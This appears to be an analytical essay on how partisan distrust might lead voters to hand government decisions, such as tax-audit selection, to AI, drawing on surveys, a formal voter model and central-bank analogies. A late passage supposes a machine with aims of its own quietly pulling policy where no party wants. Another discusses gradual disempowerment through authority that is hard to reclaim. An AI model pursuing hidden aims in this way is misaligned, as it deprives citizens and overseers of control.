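# Political polarization and the voluntary delegation of authority to AI

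## How could dislike of political opponents lead people to hand decisions to AI?

Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that officials once did alone. People welcome or resist this for reasons such as cost, speed and fear of error, and political polarization may be another. Someone who distrusts the other party may prefer to let AI decide because it seems nonpartisan.

Suppose a Republican governor appoints the head of a state's tax-audit office, and the state asks voters whether an AI system should choose which returns to audit instead. A Democratic voter may think an experienced auditor would do the job better but still vote for the AI, fearing that the governor's appointee will target Democrats. Under a Democratic governor, the same voter might well vote to keep the human auditor. The AI is the same in both cases, so any difference between the two votes comes from who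 would otherwise decide.

A vote for an AI would be voluntary delegation. Delegation means giving another agent the authority to decide, not just asking for its advice. It is voluntary when people or their governments choose it, as opposed to power that an AI seizes or a few people impose.

### Measuring dislike of the other party

Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, as distinct from disagreement over policy. *Party Attitudes*, from the University of Arizona, gives the example of two people who hold nearly identical positions on taxes but still see each other as selfish or a threat.

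Researchers usually measure dislike of political opponents with a "feeling thermometer". The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, asks people to rate each party from 0 to 100, where 50 is neither warm nor cold and anything lower is unfavourable. Researchers then subtract a person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own, so someone who gives their own party 70 and the other party 20 has a polarization score of 50.

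Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that Americans who spoke to an interviewer gave the opposite party an average warmth rating of 26 in 2024, down from 48 in 1978. People who filled in the questionnaire themselves gave ratings 6 to 8 points lower, since respondents tend to soften harsh opinions in front of an interviewer. That probably explains why the University of Arizona, using the combined ANES data, reports a lower 2024 figure of 20.6. In its series, warmth toward one's own party was 70.7 in 1978 and 70.1 in 2024, so the polarization score rose from about 23 to about 50 almost entirely because people cooled toward the other party. The move to self-completed surveys may account for a few points of that rise, but not most of it, because ratings of the other party fell by 22 points among people who spoke to interviewers.

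A cold thermometer rating is weaker evidence of hostility than it looks. Good Authority cautions that the thermometer does not measure hatred, and that people who rate "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party" may be thinking of leaders and activists more than of ordinary voters. The second point is a problem for most research on polarization but closer to an advantage for studying delegation, because the voter in the tax case is judging an officeholder, not a neighbour.

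Researchers also ask people which traits, such as hypocrisy or selfishness, they see in the other party's supporters, and how much social distance they want from them. *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?* (Bankert and Zingher, 2026) used all three measures to examine the finding that strong attachment to one party does not always bring hostility to the other. A count of strong partisans would therefore overstate how many people have this motive for preferring a machine. Independents should have less of this motive, since their average score in the University of Arizona's state survey was 35.7, compared with 62.5 among Democrats and 56.3 among Republicans.

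### Four degrees of authority

"Letting AI decide" can describe very different arrangements. In the tax-audit office they would look like this:

1. **AI advises.** The system ranks the returns, and an auditor chooses among them and may ignore the ranking.
2. **AI decides with human approval.** The system picks the returns, but no audit starts until an official signs.
3. **AI decides subject to appeal.** The audit starts at once, and the taxpayer can ask a person to review the choice.
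4. **AI decides finally.** Nobody reviews the choice.

According to Sanders and Schneier's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 lets citizens appeal an automated administrative decision to a human reviewer. Such limits on automated decisions are less firm in practice, since an official who signs two hundred of an AI system's choices in an afternoon could refuse any of them but may never do so.

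Survey answers move a long way with the degree. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked 1,488 Swiss adults in the summer of 2023 about seven kinds of decision, among them loans, hiring and the release of prisoners. When the question was how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make the decision, about 32% of answers were "rather" or "definitely" acceptable. The same people then chose the best way to make each decision:

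| Preferred arrangement | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 7% |
| AI decides, a human always checks | 26% |
| A human decides with AI advice | 41% |
| A human decides without AI | 26% |

The first two rows add up to 33%, almost exactly the share who had called an AI decision acceptable. Many of those respondents may have been picturing a person checking the result, although averages cannot show whether the same people gave both answers. A headline could accurately report from these data that a third of people accept AI decisions, or that one in fourteen do. The questionnaire, though careful, offered no option for a decision that stands unless someone appeals.

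Support among Americans drops similarly when AI would make the decision rather than assist with it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that, of 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026, 34% would let AI assist with hiring and 26% with parole, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on either.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries by Jungherr and colleagues, found the same trend for military AI. Support for using AI in lethal force was highest when the system only helped identify targets, lower when it suggested attacks to a human, and lowest when it destroyed enemy units without human intervention. For non-lethal uses, support differed much less between the three levels of authority. However, each level involved a different task, so the results can't separate the effect of the AI's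 authority from the effect of the task.

The task itself makes a good deal of difference to whether people want AI involved. According to Pew Research Center figures in Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), 70% of Americans favour AI helping to detect financial crime, while 60% oppose any role for it in decisions about how to govern the country. Choosing whom to audit arguably involves both detecting financial crime and governing.

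Support for one degree of delegation is therefore a poor guide to support for another. People who like AI as an adviser may do so because a human makes the final decision, and may stop supporting it if the AI decides instead. We also can't infer much about the voter in the tax case from general questions about AI. In a YouGov poll, 63% of Americans said they would never trust AI to make political decisions, but the question didn't name a human alternative. Such answers may reflect algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment even when a machine does as well or better, or its opposite, algorithm appreciation. Neither term describes a preference that depends on which human would otherwise decide.

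### From dislike to a lasting transfer

For dislike of opponents to end in a lasting transfer of authority, four things have to be true, each building on the one before:

1. Polarization makes people distrust opponents in office.
2. That distrust makes AI look better by comparison, provided AI seems neutral.
3. The preference changes what governments do.
4. The authority is hard to take back.

A chain like this can be less likely to hold than any of its links. If each of the four links has a 70% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 24% chance (0.7⁴). Few studies test more than one link, and evidence for one link does not support the next.

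Much of the evidence on links 1 and 2 comes from survey experiments. Researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, show each group a slightly different text, and ask everyone the same question. Because the groups are random, they should be alike on average in age, party, temperament and everything else. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference. An ordinary poll cannot establish causation. For example, it might show that people who dislike the president also like AI, but only because both attitudes are common among the young.

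*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,594 responses, a third each on tax, welfare and bail, divided among one condition with human decision-makers and four with AI. The five groups range from 694 to 743 responses, about as even as random assignment usually gets. Respondents then rated statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" on a seven-point scale. A design like this measures people's opinions minutes after they read a paragraph. It doesn't record votes or laws, so it cannot test link 3.

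The first link is distrust of opponents in office, which is easy to find in the United States. PRRI's *Darkening Mood and Shifting Political Loyalties Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026) reports that, when given two descriptions of President Trump, 90% of Democrats agreed that he is a potentially dangerous dictator whose power should be limited, while 77% of Republicans saw him as a strong leader who should have the power he needs. Those figures concern one unusually divisive president, and distrust might be milder toward a little-known tax official. Distrust also extends to ordinary partisans. CCCR (2026), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, reports that Democrats and Republicans distrust opposing partisans in their own states more than they did in the autumn of 2024.

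Polarization may cause distrust of government, but this is harder to establish. Kelly (2025), in *Mass polarization reduces political trust*, combined surveys covering 150 country-years (one country in one year) and found lower political trust where citizens were more affectively polarized. Ideological distance between citizens made little difference. A survey experiment that changed people's beliefs about their society's level of polarization suggested that the relationship is causal.

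This supports link 1 only in part. The association was strongest among less polarized people, and Kelly found no sign that a widening gap between the two camps explained it. This pattern looks like general weariness with politics, which might make someone prefer a machine to officials of either party. The tax-audit voter's distrust is narrower and comes and goes with elections. A 2024 study by Janssen, which Kelly cites, is closer to that case. It found that the difference in trust between winners and losers after an election is larger among more affectively polarized people.

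**Link 2: Comparing AI with humans.** People seem to judge machines against the humans they have in mind. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters worried less about discrimination by AI, while those who thought about AI first were more critical of the human recruiters. The literature review in *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) includes a result closer to politics. In an American experiment on red-light cameras, Black respondents supported automated enforcement more than white respondents did, specifically when the researchers had drawn attention to racial representation in the local police.

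Neither experiment involved parties. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) extended the reasoning to partisanship with an experiment on who should set US interest rates. They argue that AI can seem like a less partisan decision-maker in a polarized society. They therefore expect people to prefer a co-partisan (someone of their own party) to AI, but to view AI more favorably when an out-partisan (someone of the opposing party) holds the post.

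This effect depends on perceived neutrality, the belief that a decision-maker favours neither party, whether or not this is true. That belief is easy to damage. Sanders and Schneier report that part of the US health department hired the data company Palantir to scan grant applications and flag those that conflict with the administration's ideology. A Democrat who knew of that system would have no reason to prefer it to a Republican official, since it applies the same policy as the official would, but to more applications.

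By late 2026 AI systems can read applications and case files, follow and translate speech, estimate risks from records and help run industrial plants, so whether to delegate public decisions to them is now a practical question. Sanders and Schneier report that the US government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in April 2026, 70% more than in the last inventory of the Biden administration. The Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to assess which new inmates are likely to misbehave. The Department of Veterans Affairs is building one that will listen to calls to its crisis line and judge the caller's risk of suicide, and the Department of Energy is testing AI control of nuclear reactors. The inventory usually describes each use in about a sentence, which is often too little to tell whether the AI advises or decides.

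This growth shows that governments can delegate, but not that polarization leads them to do it. It may not, because the voters whom distrust pushes toward AI are mostly those whose party is out of power, and the officials who could order the change are the ones they distrust. Research on a related question also gives reason to be cautious about assuming that public feeling changes institutions. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* (Druckman, Green and Iyengar, 2023) found scant evidence that affective polarization directly erodes democratic institutions, and argued that such erosion typically depends on what elites do.

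**Link 4: taking authority back.** The four degrees matter most here. An office that takes advice from AI can stop listening to it, provided it still employs people who know the work. Where AI makes the final decision, the office may have no such people left, and nobody has been reviewing the decisions closely enough to notice that they have gone wrong. Polarization could add another obstacle. Returning the audit decision to a human would mean giving it to an appointee of the governing party, and the other party would have the same reason to object that it had at the start. If many decisions were handed over and proved hard to take back, this could contribute to gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

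## When is a partisan better off under a neutral machine?

The Democratic voter in the tax-audit case may be right to vote for an AI that does the job less well than a human auditor, because a mediocre but neutral decision-maker may serve the voter better than a good one who works for the other side half the time. A small model shows how mediocre the AI can be before the voter is better off with the human. The model bears on link 2 and describes what a voter with certain preferences ought to choose, though real voters may choose differently.

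Suppose audit policies lie on a line, with a focus on large companies at one end and on small claimants at the other. The two parties' ideal policies are at −d and +d, each a distance d from the centre. The voter supports the second party and shares its ideal, +d. The voter's loss from any policy is the squared distance between that policy and their ideal, so a policy twice as far away is four times as bad.

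Under party rule, the voter's party governs with probability p and picks the voter's ideal policy, so the voter loses nothing. Otherwise the opponents govern and pick a policy 2d away, which gives the voter a loss of 4d². The voter's expected loss is therefore 4d²(1 − p).

A neutral machine aims for the centre, which costs the voter d² every time. It also makes mistakes, which in the long run favour neither side. The average squared size of those mistakes is the error variance, s², and it adds directly to the loss, for a total of d² + s². The voter gains from delegating when this total is smaller than the loss under party rule, which rearranges to:

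s² < d²(3 − 4p)

If the parties are evenly matched, p is 1/2 and the condition becomes s² < d². Suppose s² = 2. When d = 1, the voter's loss is 2 under party rule and 3 under the machine, so the voter rejects the machine. If the parties move apart to d = 2 and the machine stays the same, the loss is 8 under party rule and 6 under the machine, so the voter accepts it.

### Policy distance and dislike

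This result depends heavily on squaring the distance. If the loss were the plain distance, the voter would lose d on average under an even election and d under a perfect neutral machine, so nobody would gain by delegating. The voter in the model prefers the machine because, with squared distances, a steady moderate loss is better than a gamble between no loss and a very large one. It isn't clear that people weigh losses this way when it comes to tax audits.

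The model also leaves out affective polarization so far, since d measures disagreement over policy. One way to include it is to add a fixed loss, h, whenever the opponents govern, whatever policy they choose. The condition becomes s² < d²(3 − 4p) + h(1 − p). With d = 1 and even elections, the voter who rejected the machine above now accepts it if h is more than 2, which is half the policy loss of 4 that the opponents impose. Dislike of the opponents can therefore make delegation attractive to people whose policy views are close together. Squaring the distances is also no longer necessary, because with plain distances and even elections, any positive h makes a perfect machine the better choice.

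### Why the preference should flip with incumbency

Without the extra loss from dislike, 3 − 4p falls to zero when p reaches 3/4, so a voter whose party governs at least three-quarters of the time has nothing to gain even from a machine that never errs. Dislike raises that cut-off (to 7/8 if d = 1 and h = 4) but doesn't remove it.

If the delegation lasts only for the current term, p is 1 for supporters of the governing party and 0 for everyone else. The governing party's supporters should refuse any neutral machine, while everyone else should accept one with an error variance of up to 3d². After a change of government, the two groups should swap positions.

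A voter whose party holds office has more reason to accept a longer transfer, because the party's current term makes up less of it. Suppose d = 2 and s² = 2, the voter's party holds office now, and every later election is a coin toss. Over two terms the party can expect to govern 75% of the time, so the voter rejects the transfer. Over four terms the figure is 62.5% and the voter is indifferent. Over five it is 60%, and the voter accepts. If the party expects to win only one later election in five, the voter accepts a two-term transfer. The transfers that appeal to both sides are therefore the longer-lasting ones, which is a problem for anyone worried about losing control.

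Both sides accept this machine only when p is between 0.375 and 0.625, where neither expects to dominate. Each side decides based on the chance it believes it has. If Democrats and Republicans each put their own chances at 75%, they can't both be right, but neither will want even a perfect machine.

### A machine that leans

If the machine instead aims for a point b away from the centre, toward the opponents, the voter's loss rises to (d + b)² + s², while the loss for a voter on the favoured side is (d − b)² + s². The table uses d = 2 and s² = 2 throughout and leaves out dislike.

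| Voter's situation | Cost of party rule | Cost of machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party certain to govern | 0 | 6 | Refuse |
| Own party governs with probability 3/4 | 4 | 6 | Refuse |
| Even odds | 8 | 6 | Accept |
| Opponents certain to govern | 16 | 6 | Accept |
| Even odds, machine leans 0.5 toward opponents | 8 | 8.25 | Refuse |
| Even odds, machine leans 0.5 toward own party | 8 | 4.25 | Accept |

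A lean of 0.5, an eighth of the distance between the parties, is enough to end the agreement, since the limit is about 0.45. Better accuracy has a limited effect. With even odds, a voter should still refuse an error-free machine if it leans more than about 41% of the way from the centre to the opponents.

Both sides will refuse an exactly neutral machine if each thinks it leans 0.5 toward the other side. Evidence that many people already see AI as slanted is therefore a serious problem for the second link.

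### Central banks as insurance between rivals

Rival parties have handed decisions to outsiders before, most visibly by making central banks independent. Economists usually explain that independence as a way to control inflation, which has little to do with rivalry. Governments are tempted to boost the economy with surprise inflation before elections, but people come to expect it, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving control of monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The expected drawback was a less stable economy, since such a banker would do less to soften recessions.

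Researchers then struggled to find that drawback in the data. al-Nowaihi, Levine and Mandilaras (2006), in *Central Bank Independence and the ‘Free Lunch Puzzle’*, found no significant link between independence and either unemployment or the variability of output in 24 rich countries between 1980 and 1998. Alesina and Gatti had offered an explanation in 1995. In their model, output varies because of economic shocks and uncertainty about which party will win and set policy. An independent bank handles the shocks less well but removes the political uncertainty, so output can become steadier overall.

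This is the same tradeoff as in the tax-audit model. When each party is equally likely to win, alternating parties and a neutral machine produce the same average policy, zero, so the voter is choosing between two sources of variance, d² from elections and s² from the machine's mistakes. Alesina and Gatti also thought that polarized parties might find it hard to agree on a central bank stricter than either of them, and would agree more easily on one whose dislike of inflation fell between theirs.

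*Independent Central Banks* (Ferré and Manzano, 2020) shows that this benefit is fragile. In its model, the governing party keeps control of taxes and spending, as it does in reality. The bank then sets a different inflation rate depending on who is in office, because each party's taxes push the economy in a different direction. Changes of government therefore still cause variability, and a very strict bank can even increase it. Similarly, a neutral AI that selects tax returns for audit could produce different results after every election if the governor still set the audit office's budget and wrote the tax rules.

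Political scientists disagree about whether rivalry explains independent central banks. *The Politics of Central Bank Independence* (Fernández-Albertos, 2015), a review of the research, describes two easily confused accounts. In one, parties that expect to alternate in power for a long time both gain from a policy between their ideals. In the other, a government that expects to lose power gives control of monetary policy to bankers who share its views, so that its policy outlasts it. The second account is closer to capture than to neutrality. It implies that right-wing governments should delegate more often, because their views on inflation are usually closer to central bankers', but studies of many countries don't find this.

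Britain fits the second account badly too. Margaret Thatcher resisted an independent Bank of England partly because it would "reduce the electorate's fear of a Labor government", and a Labour government eventually granted independence. The simple model leaves out her concern because it treats p as fixed, when a neutral body that makes the opponents less frightening also makes them more likely to win.

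Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, also let the odds of winning an election depend on the bank, but reach the opposite conclusion about who benefits. In their model, voters can judge the incumbent's competence but not the challenger's. A strict bank limits the inflation voters expect from a mediocre incumbent, and does less to cushion the economy if the challenger turns out to be incompetent. Cautious voters therefore stay with the incumbent, so governments that care only about re-election should want strict central bankers.

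In data on 20 developed countries from 1980 to 1998, a one-standard-deviation increase in the strength of the central bank's price-stability mandate was associated with a 7.5-percentage-point higher chance of re-election. Dziuda and Pflueger don't present this as causal. They also found that re-election was somewhat less likely where the executive had less control over appointments to the bank. This weaker result would also fit the insurance account, since shaky governments have more reason to insure themselves. A government may still delegate for electoral reasons unrelated to distrust of its rivals.

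### Locking in a policy, or keeping a truce

The same question arises with regulatory agencies. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that politicians who fear losing office protect their agencies from their successors with detailed statutes, professional staff and limits on oversight, even though these protections make the agencies less effective. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, modeled the argument as a repeated game and reached a more complicated conclusion.

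Two groups compete for power over repeated rounds, and each has a fixed probability of winning any given round. The winner enacts its programme and decides whether to scrap the other's. A group gets 1 if only its own programme stands, and between 0 and 1 if both do. The groups can keep a truce in which neither scraps the other's programme, backed by the threat that one violation ends it for good. The truce holds under the widest range of conditions when the groups are evenly matched, because a group that nearly always wins has little to fear from retaliation and so little reason to show restraint.

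De Figueiredo then lets each group make its programme permanent the first time it wins, by giving up some of the programme's value. If the loss is small, both groups accept it, and if it is very large, neither does. In between, only the group that rarely wins accepts it. Moe's examples, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, fit this pattern because both served interests that had long been shut out of power. So do the incumbents in the tax-audit model, where a party that expects to lose most later elections accepts the machine for a much shorter transfer.

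The truce complicates the case for machines. De Figueiredo also analyzes a version with one policy line and squared losses, the same assumptions as in the tax-audit model. When the groups care about the future almost as much as the present, they can sustain a policy exactly halfway between them as long as each wins between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. Leaving out dislike, both sides would accept a perfect neutral machine in exactly the same range. Patient rivals who would both accept such a machine could therefore get the same policy by restraining themselves, without delegating. The machine's advantage is that neither side has to trust the other to keep the bargain, since affective polarization tends to destroy that trust.

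Insurance is also worth little if the next government can cancel it. Moe thought protection worked in the United States because so many people can block a new law, including one that would repeal an old one. In a parliamentary system, a new majority can repeal what the last one passed, so rivals there have to rely on the truce. Even formal independence may not hold. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors in under two years. Incumbents have the strongest reason to cancel the arrangement, and they often have the power to do it.

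### Partisans and the Federal Reserve

The models concern parties and groups, and voters might not reason this way. One test is whether partisans place more value on the independence of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), when they expect the other side to win an upcoming election.

DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025), in *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, surveyed about 1,500 Americans on 6 August 2024, shortly after Joe Biden left the presidential race. (DiGiuseppe also worked on *Ad Machina*, the interest-rate experiment with AI.) The sample came from an online panel and matched the population on age, sex and party. Everyone read an explanation of how the Fed works and said whether its independence should decrease or increase, on a five-point scale. About 30% wanted less independence and under 20% wanted more. The researchers then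 divided respondents at random into four groups and asked again:

- The control group got no information about who would gain power.
- A second group read that a less independent Fed would probably mean more power for the president.
- A third read the same text, plus a passage saying that Donald Trump was likely to win.
- The fourth read the text about the president, plus a passage saying that Kamala Harris was likely to win.

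Learning that the president would gain power raised support for independence modestly, by 24% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). Compared with the control group, support rose by 44% of a standard deviation among partisans told that the other party would probably win, but by only 15% among those told that their own party would.

A stricter, preregistered comparison was between these respondents and people who had read about the president but not about the race. Expecting a co-partisan to win lowered support by 13% of a standard deviation (confidence interval 2% to 28%). Expecting an out-partisan to win raised support, but the increase was not statistically significant. The effect of the election passages came mainly from Democrats.

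After Trump's victory, DiGiuseppe and colleagues surveyed 1,022 of the same people again. Democrats now favored more independence for the Fed than they had before, and Republicans favored less. This is not an experiment, because three months of other news separated the two surveys, but it is hard to think of another event that would have pushed the parties in opposite directions. Of all the results, this one looks most like the flip in the model.

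Support for independence rose a little even among people who expected their own side to win. A voter certain of winning should not react that way, but the passage about Trump put his chance of winning at 65%, below the 75% at which the model's voter would refuse a perfect neutral body. Respondents may also trust experts more than presidents on interest rates. About 80% of partisans expected their own candidate to win, which must have limited how much the passages could change. In the model, that much optimism on both sides would make it hard to win support for a neutral arbiter.

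The study also gives some reason to prefer the version of the model that includes dislike. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in whether they would personally benefit from higher or lower interest rates, and the effect of learning about the president did not depend on which would benefit them. If the parties' voters want much the same policy, d is small, and something else must explain why they care so much who is president. Affective polarization is the obvious candidate, though the experiment didn't manipulate it.

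Two other surveys support the same conclusion. Anson (2024) found in *Fed Up* that Democrats' and Republicans' support for the Fed diverged when they were reminded that it was becoming less politically independent. In New Zealand, Hayo and Neumeier (2018) asked about a clause that lets the government override the central bank. A third of respondents supported it, a third opposed it and a third were unsure. People who trusted the government were less supportive of the bank's independence, although this is only a correlation.

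All of this evidence concerns an existing institution staffed by people. Wanting to keep the Fed out of an opponent's control is a weaker commitment than wanting to create a new authority, and weaker still than wanting to give that authority to a machine.

### What the model leaves out

The voter in the model cares only about results. Real voters may also value having a say, and may resent losing it even when policy improves. With d = 2, s² = 2 and even odds, the machine's advantage is 2, so any voter who values taking part at more than 2 should refuse the machine.

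The machine is also unaccountable. A party that audits badly can lose the next election, and the fear of losing may make it audit better, whereas the machine stays in place whatever errors it makes. Independent central banks have the same problem. Supporters of independence answer that the banks explain their decisions, follow a legal mandate and stick to technical matters on which interests barely conflict. Fernández-Albertos doubts that this is enough, because central banks can't avoid choices that benefit some groups at the expense of others. Choosing whom to audit favors some groups over others more openly than setting an interest rate does.

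Rival parties also disagree about more than one issue, so they can trade concessions, and each decision they hand over to a machine leaves them less to trade. If one party cares mostly about audits and the other mostly about schools, each can concede the issue it cares less about, and both end up close to what they want. Both would be worse off than under that bargain if one machine set audit policy halfway between their positions and another did the same for schools.

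The most important omission from this analysis is the possibility that the machine has aims of its own. The analysis assumes that the machine's mistakes are random and that any lean is toward one of the parties, so at least one side has a reason to object. Suppose the machine pulls policy a distance m in a direction that neither party wants. This adds m² to everyone's loss, and with even odds both sides still accept the machine as long as m² is below d² − s². The further apart the parties are, the more of this harm both will accept. If s² = 2, for example, the limit on m² is 2 when d = 2 and 7 when d = 3.

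## How willing are people to let AI decide?

The tax-audit model also leaves out how people feel about machines themselves, and those feelings set the baseline for link 2. Mild distrust of an opponent could be enough to make people choose AI if they already lean toward it, but the distrust would have to be strong if they dislike the idea.

### Aversion, appreciation and what separates them

Psychologists have disagreed for years about whether people avoid algorithms or prefer them. *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2015) let people bet on forecasts made by either a statistical model or a human. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg et al., 2019) found the opposite. Its participants made an estimate and then revised it further toward the advice they received when they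 thought the advice came from an algorithm rather than from people. One difference is that Logg's participants had generally not seen the algorithm fail.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 such studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than a human and the decision doesn't need to be tailored to the individual. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer diagnosis, where patients often prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI system because they feel that a diagnosis should take account of their particular circumstances.

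The pooled results fit this idea. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI, with d = 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Everywhere else they preferred humans, and the preference was nearly twice as large, with d = −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). Here d is the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans, divided by the standard deviation. If responses follow a bell curve, a d of 0.27 means that a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human only about 58% of the time. With a d of −0.50, the human's rating would be higher only about 64% of the time.

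The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the four possible combinations. The table gives the average d for each after the researchers removed eight outliers. The brackets show the range in which about 80% of new results should fall.

| | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 (−0.14 to 0.67) | −0.43 (−0.67 to −0.19) |
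| AI seems less capable | −0.47 (−1.12 to 0.17) | −0.36 (−0.87 to 0.15) |

Even in the most favorable combination, the range extends below zero, so a new study of that combination could easily find aversion to AI. The two conditions therefore predict the average much better than any single case. They still did better than the popular idea that people trust AI with analytical decisions and humans with emotional ones. Thirteen coders rated 93 kinds of decision on both qualities, and neither rating helped predict when people would prefer AI.

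Political decisions differ in whether AI seems more capable than people and in whether they call for personal treatment. Pew Research Center (2025) found Americans more open to AI in weather forecasting and drug development than in religion or matchmaking, and government does work of both kinds. Forecasting tax revenue is much like forecasting the weather. A parole hearing is about one prisoner's circumstances, so people will probably want a human to decide even if AI predicts reoffending better. Setting the tax rate needs no personal treatment, since the same rate applies to everyone with the same income. But people disagree about what a good rate would be, so it's hard to see what would convince them that AI would choose better.

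The decision about whom to audit is harder to place in the table, and polarization might change where it belongs. A Democrat who fears a Republican auditor doesn't want personal treatment, because an auditor who looks closely at individuals may notice their party. The same voter might also consider a skilled but hostile auditor less capable than a mediocre machine. Both changes would move the decision toward the top left of the table. The meta-analysis can't confirm this, because the human in its studies is usually a doctor, recruiter or adviser rather than a political opponent.

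Few of the articles in the meta-analysis concern government. None is dated later than 2022, so most of this evidence predates everyday chatbot use. AI systems have since become far more capable, and if people notice, more decisions should move to the top row. But in Baumann and colleagues' Swiss surveys, acceptance of AI decisions fell after generative AI arrived, so greater capability may not bring greater acceptance.

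Surveys may also overstate willingness. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation of AI when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behavior. A second meta-analysis, summarized in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people who had to decide whether to follow advice preferred it from a human, while people who merely judged the advice had no clear preference. The preference for humans was also weaker when the decision felt remote. Someone answering a poll about an AI government is only judging the idea, and for most people the prospect is remote.

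### Choosing who divides the money

Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, avoided part of this problem by using real money. They asked people to choose who would redistribute their earnings, which makes the experiment a small version of tax policy. The 212 participants came from a pool at the University of Hamburg, and 98% were students. The experiment went as follows:

1. Everyone looked at two paintings and picked a favorite. A few participants then became human decision-makers, and the rest became earners.
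2. The earners collected tokens by luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (a puzzle from an intelligence test).
3. The researchers paired the earners, showed them both people's tokens, and asked each whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute them. If the two disagreed, chance settled whose choice counted.
4. For each kind of token, the decision-maker could leave the earnings alone, share them equally or give them all to one person.
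5. After six rounds with different partners, the earners saw the results and rated each one for fairness and for how happy they were with it.

The human received the same fee whatever the outcome and was told only to be fair. The algorithm imitated 506 people in Britain and Germany who had said earlier what a fair division would be. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, about 76% of the 506 left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76%.

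To test whether people choose algorithms to avoid bias, Chugunova and Luhan ran two versions of their experiment. In one, nobody learned which painting anyone else had picked. In the other, the earners and the human decision-maker all saw who had picked which painting. In earlier experiments, even a shared taste in paintings made people favor their own group.

Earners chose the algorithm 63.25% of the time without the information about paintings and 63.89% of the time with it. Even among those who had reason to fear the human, because only their partner shared the human's taste, the rate was just 64.63%. Among those who could hope for favoritism, the rate was 63.41%. None of these differences is statistically significant.

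This is evidence against link 2, since the possibility of a biased human should drive people to a neutral machine. The evidence isn't strong, because with 246 choices in each of the last two groups, a real difference of several percentage points could have gone undetected. Liking different paintings is also very different from belonging to different parties, and the human decision-makers did not actually favor their own group.

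The participants did notice the threat. Revealing the paintings lowered their fairness ratings by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but it didn't change whom they chose. People who thought humans could easily be unbiased also showed a weak tendency to choose the human more often. A general belief about human bias may therefore matter more than a specific reason to suspect one decision-maker. If so, that belief would produce a preference for machines that would persist when a different party took office.

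It is unclear why most people preferred the algorithm. It drew on the opinions of hundreds of people, while the human was a single stranger who might have odd ideas about fairness. People may have chosen the algorithm to get the typical opinion, which is closer to holding a referendum than to trusting an AI system's judgment. Chugunova and Luhan considered this explanation and found that people who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm, which counts somewhat against the explanation.

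After seeing the results, participants rated the human's decisions about a quarter of a point fairer than the algorithm's, even when the researchers accounted for who gained and who lost. But the difference shrinks to about an eighth of a point, and is no longer statistically significant, when the analysis includes extra participants who could not choose the decision-maker.

Inconsistency mattered more. Decisions that followed no recognizable principle of fairness scored about 1.4 points lower, whoever made them, and they made up 13% of the algorithm's decisions but only 3% of the human's. Chugunova and Luhan expect a more sophisticated algorithm to avoid this problem. That seems right, because the inconsistency came from drawing separately at random for each kind of token.

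People therefore chose the algorithm before they knew its decisions and were, if anything, less satisfied with it afterwards. Public support for giving authority to AI could fade in the same way, which would be a problem if the authority were hard to take back.

### A poll in which 41% would hand over public policy

Pollsters have asked about government more directly, but the answers vary widely. One of the highest figures comes from Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), a survey of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39. It found that 41% supported taking power away from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions, while 49% were opposed and 10% were unsure. Opponents felt more strongly, with about a third of all respondents strongly opposed and a fifth strongly in favor.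 Support was 46% among men and 37% among women.

The wording of the questions, in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), helps to explain the result, because the pollsters gave respondents only reasons to say yes. Before asking for an opinion, they told respondents that advances in AI had led some people to suggest a more influential role for it, and that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of officials, agencies and politicians. They then asked respondents to suppose that AI continues to improve. They didn't mention mistakes, appeals, who would own the system or whether voters could get rid of it.

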